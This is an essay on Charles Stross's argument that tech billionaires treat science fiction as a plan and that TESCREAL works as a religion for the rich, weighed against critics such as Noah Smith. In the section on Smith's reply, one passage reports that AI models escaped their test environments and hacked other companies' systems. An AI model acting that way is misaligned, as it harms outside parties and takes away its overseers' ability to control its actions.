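# Charles Stross on TESCREAL, tech billionaires and the Torment Nexus

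## Charles Stross, the term TESCREAL and the Torment Nexus joke

Charles Stross is a British science fiction writer who has argued since November 2023 that some of the richest men in the technology industry are trying to build the science fiction they read when they were young. He thinks a set of beliefs known by the acronym TESCREAL drives them, and that the result is dangerous for everybody else. He made this case in a talk, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", and then in an opinion piece for Scientific American. He has since added to it on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, and in interviews.

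This argument is slightly odd coming from Stross, because his best-known novel is full of the things he now objects to people pursuing.

### Stross and *Accelerando*

Stross worked in computing before becoming a full-time writer in 2000. He trained as a pharmacist and, according to his speaker biography for a 2017 Chaos Computer Club conference, quit after the second police stake-out. He then took a computer science degree and became the first programmer at a successful dot-com startup, which he tried to leave just as the bubble burst. In the same years he worked as a technical author and wrote the monthly Linux column for the British magazine Computer Shopper. He has won three Hugo awards for best novella. He therefore knows the software business from working in it, though at its British edge and a long time ago.

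The Singularity, an idea Stross took from the American novelist Vernor Vinge, has shaped his career more than any other influence, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stross, Charles*. It is a supposed point at which technological progress, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for anyone to foresee or control. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through it, in nine linked stories first published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between 2001 and 2004. The entry calls the book the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to depict what a Singularity would do to human life.

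The book opens in Amsterdam, early in this century. Manfred Macx, who gives away his business ideas, takes a phone call from what claims to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. The callers turn out to be copies of lobsters' nervous systems running on a computer. This is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind into a machine. By the middle of the book, Manfred's daughter Amber and 62 others have uploaded themselves to crew a starship the size of a Coke can. Meanwhile, as a review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) describes, a substantial fraction of the solar system's mass goes from "dumb matter" to computronium, which is matter engineered to do as much computing as physics allows. By the end, the dismantled planets have become one vast solar-powered computer, the minds inside it run an economy in which ordinary humans can't compete, and Amber's crew come home to find they are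 bankrupt.

Stross said in a 2013 blog post that the novel is not a happy story. He pointed out that most of humanity is wiped out and then resurrected in mutilated form, and that the family's lovable robot cat is a front for a superintelligence that manipulates them. But the horrors happen mostly in the background, and the foreground is so crowded with inventions that a reader can easily come away wanting some of them.

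Stross drew many of those inventions from the Extropians mailing list, an email discussion group that grew up in the 1990s around extropianism, a largely libertarian movement in favour of life extension, mind uploading, AI and the settlement of space. Its members debated the engineering and politics of these ideas when hardly anyone else took them seriously. Stross turned that material into a prize-winning novel and gave it a much larger audience. He now criticises ideas he helped to popularise, which gives him some authority on where they came from but also means he is not a neutral critic, as he admits.

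His doubts are older than the talk. In June 2011, the date of Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity*, he published an essay called "Three arguments against the singularity", which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. Stross explained in the essay that he kept getting email from people who had read his novel *Accelerando* and assumed he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot". The emails are a small, first-hand example of readers taking a novel for a programme. He summarised his own view as Santa Claus doesn't exist. He expected no "hard take-off, or a slow take-off", meaning no runaway growth in machine intelligence at any speed, only machines that became more and more attentive to human needs. He also already objected to libertarian economics, which he thought would either fail or produce a "post-industrial feudalism" if anyone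 acted on it.

He came closer to the later argument in December 2017, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, his keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig, which The Parallax's *This is not the future sci-fi writer Charlie Stross predicted* describes as Europe's largest hacker gathering. He introduced himself as someone whose job is to tell lies. In the abstract, which Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) reprinted, he argued that science fiction goes wrong when writers look at "the shiny surface of new technologies" without asking how people will use them, and when they take stories of progress at face value without asking whose agenda those stories serve. He presented this in 2017 as a fault in writers, himself included, but by 2023 he was worrying about what happens when very rich readers think the same way.

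Stross has lately left these ideas out of his fiction, too. He wrote in *Charlie's Diary* in November 2025 that his new space opera setting has no general AI, no superintelligent AI, no uploading of minds to machines, "and above all no singularity".

### TESCREAL

The acronym is not Stross's. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined it. Gebru is a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team and who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute after an acrimonious exit from the company in December 2020. Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas who works on human extinction and on what people have believed about it. They hold that seven movements overlap so much, in their members and in their origins, that critics should treat them as one bundle:

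- Transhumanism is the belief that people should develop and use technologies to enhance themselves. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, gives a range of examples that runs from indefinitely long lives to a sense of echolocation.
- Extropianism is the largely libertarian form of transhumanism that Stross met on the mailing list.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that the Singularity is coming, probably soon, and that people should work to bring it about or to make it go well.
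- Cosmism, in the modern sense, is the hope that humans will merge with their machines, spread to the stars and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism here means the movement around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better by finding and correcting their own biases, and many of whom worry about AI. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
- Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the ways of helping others that do the most good.
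- Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

These are roughly the definitions an adherent would accept. (Ozy Brennan, who supplied the examples for the first, is a critic of the acronym, writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism.) Stross's own are less friendly. *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like…*, a blog post that quotes the talk at length, includes his definition of longtermism as the belief that we should "discount short-term harms to real existing human beings" if doing so brings humanity closer to colonising the universe. He describes effective altruism in much the same way in the Scientific American piece. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets is an effective altruist by the definition in the list, but it is hard to say what they are by Stross's, because they are spending the money only on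 present-day suffering. His definitions are conclusions about where the beliefs lead, so a reader new to the subject should probably learn the neutral ones first.

According to Globaia, an online guide to the bundle, Gebru and Torres use the C in TESCREAL for the cosmism of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and looked forward to uploaded minds, sentient AIs and the engineering of spacetime. Stross means Russian cosmism, which Nikolai Fyodorov began in the nineteenth century and which made immortality, the resurrection of the dead and the settling of space humanity's common task. The two have plenty in common, but Stross also makes a historical claim, that a Russian mystic's ideas reached California through science fiction. One could accept Gebru and Torres's bundle without accepting that claim.

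The term was very new when Stross picked it up. Gebru and Torres first used it in a draft paper in 2023, and journalists were writing about it by May of that year. In June, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres wrote for the news site Truthdig, introduced it as a strange word that readers might have noticed over the past few months. Torres also reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", which is unusual because critics coined the label and most of the people it covers would not choose it. The finished paper came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024, after Stross's talk and article. When he used the term, it had circulated for months in the press and on social media but did not yet have a published academic case behind it.

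### The Torment Nexus

Alex Blechman, a writer and game designer, posted the joke on Twitter in 2021. In the first of its two lines, a science fiction author explains that the Torment Nexus in their book was a cautionary tale. In the second, a tech company announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the classic novel that inspired it, *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

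Blechman never explains what a Torment Nexus does, and the joke works better for it because the name is enough. The company's engineers have plainly read the novel, remember the device in detail and are proud to have built it, but they missed the warning in the book's title. The phrase soon became shorthand for any real product that resembles something from a dystopian novel. Stross calls the joke "a worryingly accurate summary" of Silicon Valley.

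The joke doesn't fit his argument perfectly, because the author in Blechman's joke meant to warn people, and Stross mostly denies that science fiction writers intend warnings. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted a passage from the talk in which Stross insists that writers are entertainers, not futurists, and says they like the Torment Nexus "because it's a cool setting for a noir detective story". He held to this view in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025). Asked which of his ideas had come true, he named a few, including the unthinking AI that meddles in human relationships in his novel *Rule 34*, but he attributed such hits to accident.

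Stross makes two complaints that are easily confused, sometimes in one sentence, as when he writes that the billionaires have mistaken "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". One is that they ignore good advice by building things that novelists warned against. The other is that they build things a novelist made up to keep a detective story moving. In that case there was no advice to ignore, and the mistake was to think the novelist knew something about the future. The first complaint requires evidence that the book really was a warning, while the second requires only a billionaire who treats a story as a forecast or a plan. *Accelerando* arguably falls under both, because Stross wrote it as a horror story to entertain readers, and some of them took it for a promise.

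### The talk and the article

Stross gave the talk at a conference in Stuttgart in the second week of November 2023, and the text was on his blog by Friday 10 November. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), from the same day, dates the talk to "earlier this week". The British government had held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of the month, with the prime minister interviewing Elon Musk on stage. Stross was critical of the summit. He thought politicians were setting policy based on fears that came from stories by people like him.

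Stross wrote the talk to be spoken, and it reads that way. He swears and appears throughout as a character. The same blogger warned readers that the talk is long but urged them to make the time. Ben Werdmuller (2023) linked to the text within hours under its own title, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, and highlighted the opening, in which Stross offers "a heartfelt apology for my part in the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power". The apology is a joke, since no novelist put Musk or Peter Thiel where they are, but it may be partly serious, because Stross wrote *Accelerando*.

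The Scientific American piece appeared on 20 December 2023 as *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…*. Stross wrote its thousand or so words for people who follow science but may never have heard of an extropian. He therefore names the billionaires and their projects at once, explains TESCREAL in a paragraph, and covers the history of American science fiction in two more. He drops the swearing and the apology. He still calls himself a popular entertainer, but he does not mention *Accelerando* or the mailing list, so someone who read only this version would not learn that he had once supplied some of the material. He is still hostile to TESCREAL, which he calls "essentially a theological program" that exists to enrich its high priests.

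Stross's claims are easier to pin down in the article than in the Stuttgart talk, because he had to state them in few words. But the article gives only half a sentence to each of the beliefs that Gebru and Torres took a long paper to connect. The Torment Nexus joke was the title of the talk, so the audience had it in mind from the start. In the magazine, Stross saves it for the end, then adds his own image of the billionaires driving a car while everyone else is stuck in the passenger seat, hoping there is no cliff ahead.

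## The claim that billionaires treat science fiction as a plan

Stross's image of the car and the cliff comes at the end of an argument in four steps. He doesn't number them in the Scientific American article, but they are easy to separate:

1. Today's technology billionaires grew up on science fiction and now spend their money on its inventions.
2. The people who wrote it were entertainers, who reworked earlier stories to please an audience and were not trying to forecast anything.
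3. The stories they reworked came with the politics of the people who shaped the genre, among them Hugo Gernsback, John W. Campbell and Ayn Rand.
4. So billionaires who build what they read about impose those politics on everyone else.

Stross names five men whose combined wealth he puts at more than half a trillion dollars: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Unlike the others, Andreessen draws his criticism for a manifesto advocating unregulated technology rather than for an invention.

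For the second step, Stross compares science fiction writers to large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to write from a huge body of text, and if earlier LLMs wrote much of that text, the new one tends to produce more of the same. Stross thinks science fiction writers are in a similar position because they learned the trade from older science fiction, which also taught their readers what to expect, and writers who need to earn a living meet those expectations. The comparison matters because it is his only explanation of how the opinions of an editor in the 1930s could reach a boy reading paperbacks in 1980.

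This account is a bit too simple, though. In the 1980s the novelist William Gibson published a story about a photographer who hallucinates the gleaming future promised in the 1930s and cures himself by watching trashy films. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, reads the story as a sly history of science fiction. Unlike most LLM output, it deliberately makes fun of the material it draws on.

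The last step in the argument comes from the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder, who told Stross that "every technology comes with an implied political agenda". Stross adds that the "tech plutocracy" seems intent on imposing its agenda on the whole planet. In the passage of his Stuttgart talk that *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* reproduces, however, he had said a month earlier that the billionaires were "inadvertently" driving government policy on privacy, face recognition and generative language models.

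### Gernsback, Campbell and Rand

Gernsback was an inventor and publisher who started the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Stross describes the fiction Gernsback promoted as a mixture of the American dream of getting rich, uncritical trust in technology and "a side order of frontier colonialism". He likens it to Italian futurism, an art movement that celebrated speed, machinery and violence, and thinks both were wide open to far-right ideas. Campbell edited the rival *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971 and promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Stross calls him a racist, a sexist and a red-baiter. Rand, a bestselling novelist, held that laissez-faire capitalism was the only social system compatible with her philosophy. Stross thinks the philosophy's appeal to billionaires is obvious.

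Stross covers this history in two paragraphs, but others have added some detail. Farrell notes that Gernsback also published a short-lived magazine called *Technocracy Review*. The technocrats, a movement of the Great Depression, wanted engineers to take charge of industry and proposed a currency based on energy. Farrell finds much the same tone in Andreessen, whose manifesto also borrows from the Italian futurist Marinetti, so in that one case Stross's comparison with futurism is more than an analogy. Campbell addressed his readers as "you and I". Dilettante Army's *Tomorrows That Never Were* says magazines like his taught readers to think that they alone could see where the world was heading.

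These people's politics, however, were incompatible. The technocrats wanted engineers to take over industry, while Rand wanted its owners left alone. But they were all confident that talented people with machines could fix the world if others got out of the way. J. G. Ballard, a British science fiction writer whom Farrell quotes, said in 1967 that all American science fiction from 1930 to 1960 radiated this certainty. That confidence seems a safer description of what the genre passed on than white supremacism or laissez-faire, though it is still a political attitude.

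### The projects and their sources

Whether the billionaires really are building what they read is easiest to check one project at a time.

| Project | Source | Warning, hope or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's colony on Mars | No single book; Musk cites Asimov's *Foundation* and recommends Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy | Mostly hope |
| The names of Musk's landing barges | Spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels | Hope, of a socialist kind |
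| Bezos's orbital habitats | Gerard K. O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1976) | Hope, but a proposal and not a novel |
| Zuckerberg's Metaverse | Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) | Warning, though more about the society than the device |
| The name of Thiel's company Palantir | The seeing-stones in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* | Warning, but Thiel took only the name |

The men have mostly been open about their reading. The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* reports that Bezos grew up on Asimov, Heinlein and *Star Trek*. Thiel told his venture fund in 2009 to concentrate on "science-fiction-type investing", meaning space, robots and AI, according to *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*, a blog post about a 2026 Atlantic article by Gal Beckerman. In January 2026 Musk told Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, and senior Pentagon officials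 that the purpose of his rocket company SpaceX was to "make 'Star Trek' real". TheWrap's *Elon Musk Wants to Make ‘Star Trek’ Real Through Space Exploration* quotes him as wanting "epic, futuristic spaceships with lots of people in them". Musk's remarks, made more than two years after Stross's argument, are strong evidence that a billionaire treats science fiction as a goal.

Yet *Star Trek* is not a warning. Ali Rıza Taşkale, in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), points out that its characters live in a society that has abolished money and left militarism behind, and he complains that Musk took the big spaceships and dropped the rest. The speech did, by coincidence, resemble Blechman's joke in one respect. *Musk and Hegseth vow to “make Star Trek real”* noticed that the slogan on the podium, "The Arsenal of Freedom", is also the title of a 1988 episode about an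 AI weapons system that wipes out a civilisation. The phrase plays on Franklin Roosevelt's "arsenal of democracy", though, and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Wants To Make 'Star Trek' Real* doubts that anyone on either man's staff had seen the episode.

Bezos's habitats are the argument's weakest example. O'Neill was a physicist who seriously proposed that people live in huge rotating colonies and move heavy industry off the Earth. Stross himself calls these "1970s plans", and if Bezos treats them as plans, he isn't mistaking fiction for a plan. He may still be wrong about the engineering or the cost.

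*Snow Crash* fits this claim best. In Stephenson's novel, the federal government has fallen apart, corporate franchises run daily life and the Mafia delivers the pizza. The hero is a pizza deliveryman who has some dignity only in a virtual world called the Metaverse. Taşkale reads the novel as a warning about where corporate power leads, and Zuckerberg renamed his company after that virtual world without addressing any of this. But the book is frightening mainly because of the collapsed country outside the headset, which Zuckerberg did not propose to build. Sam Freedman mentions in *The big idea* (2025) that Bezos, who is on Stross's list, hired Stephenson at his rocket company Blue Origin, so the writers who warn and the billionaires who fail to listen are not always separate groups.

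Palantir comes close to fitting the Torment Nexus joke. The company, which sells surveillance and analysis tools to governments, is named after the seeing-stones in Tolkien. One stone puts the wizard Saruman in touch with the Dark Lord, and another drives the ruler Denethor to madness and suicide. But Tolkien wrote fantasy about magic stones, and nobody at Palantir got the idea for its software from him.

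Stross leaves out better examples than most of the ones he lists. Taşkale describes an internal paper from September 1988 in which John Walker, a developer at the software firm Autodesk, proposed a "cyberpunk initiative" to build a doorway into cyberspace within twelve months. Cyberspace came from Gibson's *Neuromancer*, where huge corporations own it and treat hackers as disposable. Musk told investors that Tesla's Cybertruck would look like something from the dystopian film *Blade Runner*. Both men took an invention or a look from a dystopia because it was exciting, which is what Blechman's joke describes.

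The same cases count against the last step of the argument, that technologies carry the politics of the books that inspired them. O'Neill wanted his colonies to govern themselves democratically, and Banks was a socialist, but Bezos and Musk borrowed from them without adopting those politics. The politics seem to come from the owner instead. Musk boasted in his January speech that Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, is legally a city, which his company "built out of nothing". Taşkale calls it a company town, where SpaceX sets the rules and the workers live in company housing. Starbase is a good example of a billionaire imposing his politics through technology, but it doesn't involve the influence of Gernsback or Campbell.

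### Noah Smith's reply

Noah Smith's *In defense of science fiction* answers Stross's article and a similar attack by Tyler Austin Harper, a professor who studies the genre. Smith, who writes a blog on economics, accepts that people can mistake a warning for an advertisement. Michael Lewis, for example, wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of 1980s bond trading, then heard from crowds of fans who wanted to know how to get into the business. But Smith thinks Stross fails to show that this has happened with science fiction.

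Smith's first objection is that the list contains hardly any Torment Nexuses. Writers and fans generally regard settling space as a sign that a civilisation has succeeded. They usually treat longer lives and virtual worlds as good things that bring some problems. They have imagined both good and bad AI, and Smith argues that the people building it are trying to get the friendly robots of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* and avoid the Terminator. Stephenson did make fun of seasteading, Thiel's project of floating settlements beyond the reach of governments, in *Snow Crash*, but Smith isn't worried about it.

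He is mostly right about this, as the table suggests. Stross opens the article by blaming "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals", and *Snow Crash* is the only dystopian novel he then names. He can still make his other complaint, that the billionaires mistake mere entertainment for a plan, but the joke is then weaker, since a man who builds a Mars colony because he liked Mars novels may be foolish but hasn't ignored a warning.

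The part about AI has aged less well. Ed Finn's *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. The developers may well have wanted to build R2-D2, but their intentions did not prevent this. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, also describes a route from fiction to reality that Stross's article leaves out, although it compares science fiction to an LLM. Developers train LLMs on text that includes stories about AI, and those stories affect how the models behave. Anthropic has trained some models on made-up stories of AI assistants giving sound advice.

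Smith then argues that the complaint about Gernsback and Campbell is almost the opposite of the Torment Nexus argument. The company in the joke misunderstands a well-meaning author, while the billionaires in Stross's history understand the authors perfectly, and the trouble is that the authors were right-wing. Stross has a better answer to this objection. He writes in the Scientific American article that the billionaires "appear unaware of the ideological underpinnings" of what they read as children. He thinks they absorbed Campbell's message without noticing, from writers who had often done the same, rather than understanding it and agreeing with it. That view is consistent, but it doesn't need the Torment Nexus, so Smith is still right that Stross combines two different arguments.

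The most serious objection concerns cause and effect. Right-wing billionaires may have got their politics from right-wing science fiction, or they may have liked the books that suited the politics they already had. Smith admits that this is very hard to know but leans towards the second explanation because the genre is so varied, with an Ursula K. Le Guin for every Heinlein and a Banks, or "even a Charles Stross", for every Vernor Vinge. A reader who concludes that tech entrepreneurs are wonderful probably wanted to believe that already.

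Stross offers no evidence on this except that the men read these stories in their teens, before they had fortunes to justify. If most of the genre was as conservative as he says, they also had less choice than Smith imagines. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect the evidence that Banks is the author these men agree on. Bezos called him "a huge personal favourite", Zuckerberg picked one of his novels for a reading list, and Musk has described himself as a utopian anarchist of Banks's kind. Banks was a socialist, and reading him evidently hasn't made these men socialists, which counts against Stross's idea that readers absorb a book's politics. Their choice of Banks also counts against Smith, who would predict that they'd choose an author who shares their views.

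Smith ends by arguing that technology has done far more good than harm, and that most of what is dystopian about modern life comes from old problems like demagogues, monopolies and pollution. Stross would accept much of that list. In the talk he complained about rotting public infrastructure and private equity firms looting national assets. Part of his objection was that billionaires wastefully fund rockets and their own immortality "rather than, say, a wide-spectrum sterilizing vaccine against COVID19". That objection holds even if the novels they read weren't dystopian.

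The futurist who writes as tprstly (2025) blames the writers instead. *The Trouble with Blaming Sci-Fi for Silicon Valley's Obsessions* argues that they have forgotten how to imagine less dystopian futures and should learn from the past. That is an odd remedy for this problem, because the hopeful futures of the past are mostly what the billionaires are already trying to build.

### Plan, excuse or misreading

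Bloggers took up Stross's argument quickly, but most passed it on without testing it. Willison posted his extract without comment. Werdmuller linked to both the article and the talk, and wondered whether someone should pay science fiction writers for more utopian stories that leaders could draw on, much as the CIA once funded the Iowa Writers' Workshop to steer American literature. Julian Bleecker of the Near Future Laboratory, a design studio, practises design fiction, which means making objects from an imagined future so that people can think about its consequences. In a draft post, *reflecting on charlie stross avoiding the torment nexus*, Bleecker (2024) recommends this method as a cure for the careless reading Stross describes. But partway through he drops most of the criticism, deciding that Silicon Valley's use of science fiction "isn't a 'misuse'" after all and that his method would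 suit its "creative spirit".

Academics who took up Stross's claim changed it more. Boucher and McAvan begin from Stross but reject the idea that the billionaires are trying to turn fiction into fact. They think the novels serve as ready-made justifications. In Banks's Culture, vast AIs called Minds run everything for the benefit of contented humans, and a secret service called Special Circumstances does dirty work for good ends. Someone who expects AI to cause upheaval now and abundance later can use Special Circumstances to justify the upheaval and the Minds to justify expecting abundance. Taşkale is also cautious, denying that science fiction causes the projects and saying only that it helps to make certain ambitions thinkable.

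Stross has made this weaker claim too. In the opening of his talk, which Werdmuller quoted, he promised to examine science fiction's role "in providing justifications for the craziness". This is probably the best version of his argument, because Smith's question about causes doesn't undermine it. Someone can want a Mars colony for many reasons, including ego and money, and still find it useful that millions of people already think of Mars colonies as the future.

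The American historian Jill Lepore was making a related case before Stross gave his talk. She traced Musk's vision to science fiction in a podcast series, *The Evening Rocket*, which she discussed in Michigan Public's *How a love of sci-fi drives Elon Musk* (2022). Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, is about a fantasy in which corporate-owned machines replace government by consent. She argues that its architects took science fiction for "a form of technical writing, a set of assembly instructions" (quoted in *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*).

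This resembles Stross's argument, but Lepore thinks many of the books are good and the billionaires read them badly, while Stross thinks the books themselves are a large part of the problem. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, an interview about the book, Lepore calls some of the genre "terrifyingly prescient". Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in cells where a machine supplies everything, until it breaks down and they die. If Lepore is right, the billionaires should read more carefully, but on Stross's account, reading Campbell's favourites more carefully would only bring them closer to Campbell's views.

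The evidence is divided on whether the billionaires misread their science fiction. Banks and *Star Trek* support Lepore's view that they did, since their admirers in Silicon Valley plainly left the politics out. Asimov is harder to place. Taşkale reads *Foundation* as a defence of democratic institutions against lone geniuses, but its plot depends on a hidden group of scholars, which is hard to reconcile with democracy, so Musk may not have misread it very badly. Lepore herself groups Asimov with Heinlein among the "libertarian people from the 1950s" whom these men prefer to Le Guin, Octavia Butler and Ted Chiang, which brings her close to agreeing with Stross about the books.

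She also borrows an idea from Chiang that makes the billionaires' reading list less important. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills everyone because they are in the way. Chiang argued that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal like that, without pity or remorse. The history of cyberspace seems to support this. Taşkale concludes that technology companies turned Gibson's warning into "a product roadmap", but he also recounts that they first built a fairly open internet and only later arrived at the corporate one Gibson had imagined. They could have built the same corporate internet by pursuing profit, even if nobody there had heard of *Neuromancer*.

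## The claim that TESCREAL is a religion for the rich

Stross thinks TESCREAL works like a religion, and that its promises give technology billionaires a moral reason to make themselves richer. Profit may explain why their companies build what they build, but he thinks the owners also want a justification. TESCREAL promises immortality, a destiny in space and a Singularity that changes everything. He thinks its followers took these promises from Christianity and Russian cosmism.

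In the Scientific American article he calls the result "a secular quasi-religion with an implied destiny", which is to settle Mars and then the galaxy, to live forever and to put humanity's long-term interests first. He was harsher in his earlier Stuttgart talk, where he said that longtermism "posits a destiny for humanity, which of necessity makes it a secular religion", and that anyone who doesn't believe in the plans becomes a "backsliding reactionary heretic".

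In a 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, twenty years after *Accelerando* was published, Stross said TESCREAL is what happens when "relatively bright, technologically-interested former Christians" reinvent religion. He called Christianity a template for religions that combine ideas from many sources, and he thinks TESCREAL does the same with ideas about technology.

The parallels with religion are easy to draw. Mind uploading offers an afterlife, a superintelligent AI would be something like a god, and after the Singularity nothing is the same again. Greg Epstein, who trained as a humanist clergyman, adds moral codes and threats of damnation to the list (Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*). The sociologist Max Weber expected modern technology to drive out belief in mysterious forces because it could "master all things by calculation" (The Immanent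 Frame, *The Future of the Religious Past*, 2026), so on his view Silicon Valley should be one of the last places for a religion to grow.

The phrase "former Christians" doesn't fit everyone, though. Thiel says he is a Christian now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. Torres, whom Brennan quotes, instead blames 20th-century atheists who missed the meaning and hope that religion used to provide. Stross could reply that people in a mostly Christian country pick up a Christian picture of history whether or not they go to church. That seems plausible, but it is much vaguer than the claim he made to AFP.

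### Thiel's elves and the justification for wealth

Stross's main example is Thiel, who had recently told the Atlantic that he wanted to be immortal like the elves in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. These elves don't age or fall ill, and they can live as long as the world does. Stross thinks the remark shows that a billionaire holds TESCREAL's central hope and pictures it through a fantasy novel. He could have added that in Tolkien's mythology death is God's gift to humans, and that the island kingdom of Númenor drowns after its king tries to take immortality by force. Thiel's wish therefore fits the Torment Nexus joke better than his company's name does.

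But the example doesn't show that the religion justifies "self-enrichment", as Stross claims it does. Plenty of people would like to live forever, and Thiel may pay for research into it simply because he can. Stross needs an example of a rich man who justifies his fortune by appealing to humanity's future.

Sam Bankman-Fried would have been a better example for Stross. Some effective altruists have argued that it can be right to take a very well-paid job to give the money away. Bankman-Fried, a self-described effective altruist, worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. That is a fair reply, but the case still shows the reasoning Stross has in mind, because if money saves lives,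 then making more of it starts to look like a duty. That duty only makes sense for someone who gives the money away, a condition Stross leaves out. Andreessen's case is simpler. He invests in AI and argues that people who delay it are responsible for deaths, which gives others a moral reason not to interfere with his investments.

Stross is also turning the idea into fiction. He told AFP about a story in which humanity's far-future descendants have religions based on TESCREAL and fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an "AI upload heaven that nobody's actually built yet". He started from the question, "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" The story appears to be *Ghost Engine*, an unpublished space opera whose setting has no superintelligent AI and no uploading. In *The Regicide Report*, a blog post named after his latest novel, Stross (2026) says he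 plans to rewrite *Ghost Engine* again, replacing its protagonists with those of a spin-off called *Starter Pack*, and to publish it no earlier than 2027. The premise is believable, since real religions have survived many failed predictions of the end of the world, but a novel can't be evidence that TESCREAL is a faith.

### Gebru and Torres's paper

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres also compare TESCREAL with religion, but eugenics matters more to their argument. They ask why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. They answer that the goal comes from the TESCREAL beliefs, and that these beliefs descend from twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century", according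 to the introduction to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live event with both of them.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how they argue for this. They read what leading figures in the movement have written, followed investigative reporting on the money that connects its organisations, and used existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They divide eugenics into two waves:

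- The first wave began with Francis Galton, in the decades after Darwin, and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and wanted to stop the "unfit" from passing on their genes.
- The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, in theory, to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the TESCREAL bundle as an example of it.

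The biologist Julian Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics. Globaia quotes him as writing in 1957 that the human species can "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that the attitudes of the early eugenicists have survived in the TESCREAL community. They quote offensive statements by prominent members, point to support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many critics call scientific racism, and trace the community's preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism among the attitudes that remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

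The link through Huxley is real, but it doesn't prove much on its own. Most people are horrified by the first wave of eugenics because governments sterilised people by force, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Gebru and Torres know that second-wave supporters make this distinction, and they doubt that the old prejudices have gone. So the evidence about attitudes matters more than the ancestry, because it concerns people who are alive and influential. But the quotations are evidence only about the people quoted, and it is hard to tell from them how common such views are among everyone the acronym covers.

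Gebru and Torres's argument about safety doesn't depend on the history they trace to Galton. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job, but can't design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Such machines also use a great deal of energy and need more data than their developers can document. They add that a company can talk about human extinction, call itself an AI safety organisation and go on releasing unsafe products. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

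Stross tells a different history. The eugenics he mentions is the kind that was "pervasive in the genre until the 1980s", so in his version it reached the billionaires through science fiction rather than through Huxley. He also adds Fyodorov and the claim about self-enrichment.

### Whether Russian cosmism reached California

Stross has been interested in Fyodorov since at least 2011, when he blogged about him. According to Boing Boing's summary (2011), Fyodorov thought that humanity was progressing towards perfection and that death was the clearest sign it was not there yet. A war on death would give everyone a common enemy. Humanity would win by resurrecting all the dead and making everyone immortal. This would badly overcrowd the Earth, so people would also have to settle the oceans and space.

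This does sound like transhumanism, but a writer for The New Atlantis, replying to Stross's post at the time, was more cautious about claiming "any discernible intellectual influence". He compared transhumanism with Joris-Karl Huysmans's *À rebours*, an 1884 French novel whose hero finds nature dull and thinks human artifice can replace all of it. The likeness is striking, but he said he would be surprised if any leading transhumanist had read Huysmans.

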